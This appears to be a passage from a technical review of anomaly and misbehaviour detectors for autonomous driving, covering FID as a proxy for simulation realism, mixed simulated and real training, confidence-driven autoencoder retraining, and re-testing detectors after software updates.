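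Lambertenghi and Stocco compared 13 image scores with the behaviour of driving networks. FID's correlation with prediction error was 0.64 for lane keeping but only 0.24 for vehicle detection, and they compared only six translation models. A score for how well the translation preserved the one relevant object, such as the road, was more consistent. Its correlations with prediction error on individual images ranged from 0.15 to 0.57 across the two tasks.

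Some evidence also favours general scores. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) found that FID and a measure of perceptual similarity clearly tracked the agreement between object detections on real and rendered images. Li and colleagues' results explain how both findings can be true. The table gives the FID of four rendering methods and the detection scores of two planners, for which 1 is perfect.

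| Images | FID | UniAD's detection | VAD's detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real | – | 0.380 | 0.202 |
| NeuroNCAP | 40.4 | 0.125 | 0.056 |
| Street Gaussians | 42.2 | 0.253 | 0.107 |
| OmniRe | 47.2 | 0.263 | 0.107 |
| AETHER | 16.9 | 0.265 | 0.170 |

AETHER had by far the lowest FID and the best detection. However, NeuroNCAP and Street Gaussians had almost the same FID, yet UniAD detected objects twice as well with Street Gaussians as with NeuroNCAP. AETHER's much lower FID helped VAD a great deal but UniAD hardly at all. RiskMonitor's braking tests used NeuroNCAP, so poor rendering may have caused some of the collisions that RiskMonitor prevented.

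Li and colleagues also measured how far the car can stray from the recorded path before detection falls below 90% of its level on that path. The limit was 3 metres for UniAD and 2 metres for VAD. With reactive traffic, 64% of the collisions that were a planner's fault happened within these limits and with the car within 10° of its recorded direction. Developers collecting failures for a detector could discard the other collisions, since rendering errors may have caused them.

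Developers of a misbehaviour detector would learn more from comparing its scores on translated and real recordings of normal driving than from FID. If the translated images still score much lower, the translation has not removed the differences that affect the detector. This test needs no recordings of real failures, but it can't show whether recall will drop on real roads.

### Training on simulated and real data together

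A small amount of real data can correct errors that image translation cannot. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) combined simulation with a few hardware runs on a robot arm and a small racing car. Predictors based on simulation alone were 11% and 36% accurate, and adding the hardware runs raised this to 89% and 100%. The method predicts which test settings will lead to failure, which is easier than raising an alarm during a drive. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) likewise reports that adding a few real images narrowed the gap for lane-detection networks.

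An autoencoder needs only normal real driving for mixed training, but a supervised detector also needs real failures. If every dangerous example is simulated and every safe example is real, the network can get all the training labels right by recognising simulated images. It would then never raise an alarm on the road. Developers can reduce this risk by including safe driving from both sources and translating the simulated images into realistic ones, but they still need some real failures to test the detector.

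Developers who train a detector on both simulated and real frames have to decide how much weight to give the real ones. In a data set of 99,000 simulated frames and 1,000 real ones, the real frames contribute about 1% of the training loss, and the network may learn little from them. Giving each real frame 99 times the weight makes the two sources count equally, but if the real frames come from only a few drives, the network may memorise those roads.

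### Confidence-driven retraining

In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella reduce SelfOracle's false alarms using the normal driving that a car records every day once it is in use. Their method compares each image's reconstruction error with a measure of how well the car is driving at that moment, either the driving network's uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout, or the car's distance from the centre of the road.

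| | Car driving well | Car driving badly |
|---|---|---|
| High reconstruction error | Likely false alarm: use for retraining | Likely correct alarm: store separately |
| Low reconstruction error | Likely correct silence | Likely missed danger |

The method then retrains the autoencoder with more weight on images that it copies badly:

loss = Σ *wᵢ* · d(*xᵢ*, *xᵢ′*)

Here d is the reconstruction error of image *xᵢ*, and the weight *wᵢ* is based on that error before retraining. If the weight equals the error, an image with twice the error initially contributes four times as much to the loss. An earlier version of the method instead duplicated likely false alarms and removed many well-reconstructed images. The duplication made the data set grow quickly when false alarms were common.

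Stocco and Tonella tested the method only in Udacity's simulator. They had DAVE-2 drive three tracks in sunshine to collect likely false alarms for retraining, then drive in increasingly heavy rain to collect failures. The table shows averages over the tracks, with uncertainty as the measure of driving quality. False alarms are counted per frame in sunshine, and recall is measured three seconds before a failure.

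| Numbers in the bottleneck | False alarms before | After | Recall before | After |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 156 | 63 | 66% | 67% |
| 4 | 152 | 27 | 81% | 91% |
| 8 | 162 | 14 | 83% | 95% |
| 16 | 154 | 16 | 88% | 95% |

False alarms fell by 60% with SelfOracle's original two-number bottleneck and by about 90% with the two largest bottlenecks, while recall stayed about the same or rose. Using the distance from the road centre gave similar or slightly better results. Retraining also did little harm to the autoencoder's performance on images it had previously copied well. With a 16-number bottleneck, the error on these images changed by 39 on average, while the alarm thresholds lay between 253 and 326.

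The rise in recall is surprising because the tests kept the old threshold, and an autoencoder that copies images better would normally raise fewer alarms. Perhaps retraining on more sunny images made the autoencoder worse at copying rainy ones. In practice, the method sets a new threshold after retraining, so its recall could differ from the figures in the table.

These results suggest that retraining can reduce false alarms in familiar weather, but they do not show that it can adapt a detector to a real road, because the retraining images came from the same sunny tracks as the original images. On a real car, the method would also need a reliable estimate of the car's position in its lane, or a driving network that can run with dropout on.

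### When the detector learns a failure as normal

A car can misbehave while its driving network has low uncertainty and its position in the lane is perfect. If a robotaxi drove slowly past a stopped school bus, as Waymo's cars did, and the detector raised an alarm, Stocco and Tonella's method would classify the alarm as false and retrain the autoencoder on the images, giving more weight to more unusual scenes. The reconstruction error would be lower the next time, and there might be no alarm to prompt anyone to check the recording.

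Stocco and Tonella recognise this danger, though they did not see it in their experiments. Their simulator automatically recorded every crash and road departure, but a real car does not automatically record traffic violations or near misses.

They propose storing recordings of poor driving separately, keeping samples of older data, and re-testing each new detector before it replaces the old one. They recommend taking the driving system out of service if the car repeatedly breaks its safety requirements.

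Human review helps only if unreviewed recordings stay out of the training data. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026) retrain a parking-software monitor on unreviewed alarms, treating every alarm as false unless an expert confirms it. They do this to avoid overloading staff with alarms. In a driving system, this rule would train the detector to ignore any real danger that nobody had time to review.

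Developers could also wait several weeks before training the detector on new recordings, which would give them time to remove any linked to a takeover, hard braking, a citation or a complaint. Citations and a school district's cameras revealed some of Waymo's school-bus violations, so a detector retrained every night might have learned them as normal before anyone complained. Limiting the weight of any single image would reduce the damage from failures that remain in the training data.

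As a final check, developers can keep a set of known failures out of all training and reject a new detector if it misses failures the old one caught. Cheng and colleagues avoid field data by retraining EvoEye's detector in simulation, where the outcome of each run is known, and keeping it fixed in the car. The detector therefore learns only from what the simulator contains.

### Re-testing after a software update

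A detector can become less accurate when the software it monitors changes, even if the detector itself stays the same. Weiß and colleagues measured this after a real update to their automated parking software. The F1 score of their monitoring system, which reads the processor and memory use of seven programs on a server, fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Three statistical tests checked for changes in the average, spread and combinations of the readings, and after ten minutes all three had detected a change.

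The researchers then retrained the system on a mixture of 60% new and 40% old data. F1 recovered to 0.65 on the new data and was 0.69 on the old. They simulated the expert's feedback with perfect labels, so scores would probably be lower with feedback from real operators. Tests like these may also miss an update that changes the car's decisions but leaves the detector's input nearly unchanged.

How much an update affects a misbehaviour detector depends on what the detector uses:

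| Detector's input | Likely effect of an update to the driving software |
|---|---|
| Camera images | Scores barely change, but the car may fail in different scenes |
| Motion and planned paths | Scores shift if the car drives in a different style |
| Messages between modules | Scores shift if a module's errors or output format change |
| The driving network's uncertainty | The whole range of scores can shift |
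| The driving network's internal features | The old scores may become meaningless |

Detectors that use internal features are the most vulnerable when the driving system is updated. A planner retrained from new random weights can store the same information in different positions in its feature list. A detector trained on the old positions then has to be retrained, even if the car drives exactly as before. Detectors trained on recorded failures can also become outdated, because an update may introduce a new kind of failure, as with Waymo's school-bus problem.

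Lambertenghi and Weissl's review notes that software changes can require new safety evidence. For a detector, developers would need to repeat at least four tests:

1. Measure the false positive rate on normal driving by the new software, and reset the threshold if necessary.
2. Rerun stored failure scenarios in a simulator with the new software and label the outcomes again.
3. Run both software versions on the same recorded scenes and review those where their planned paths differ most. New kinds of failure are most likely to appear there.
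4. Measure lead time again. If the new software brakes later or drives faster, an alarm that used to come early enough may now come too late.
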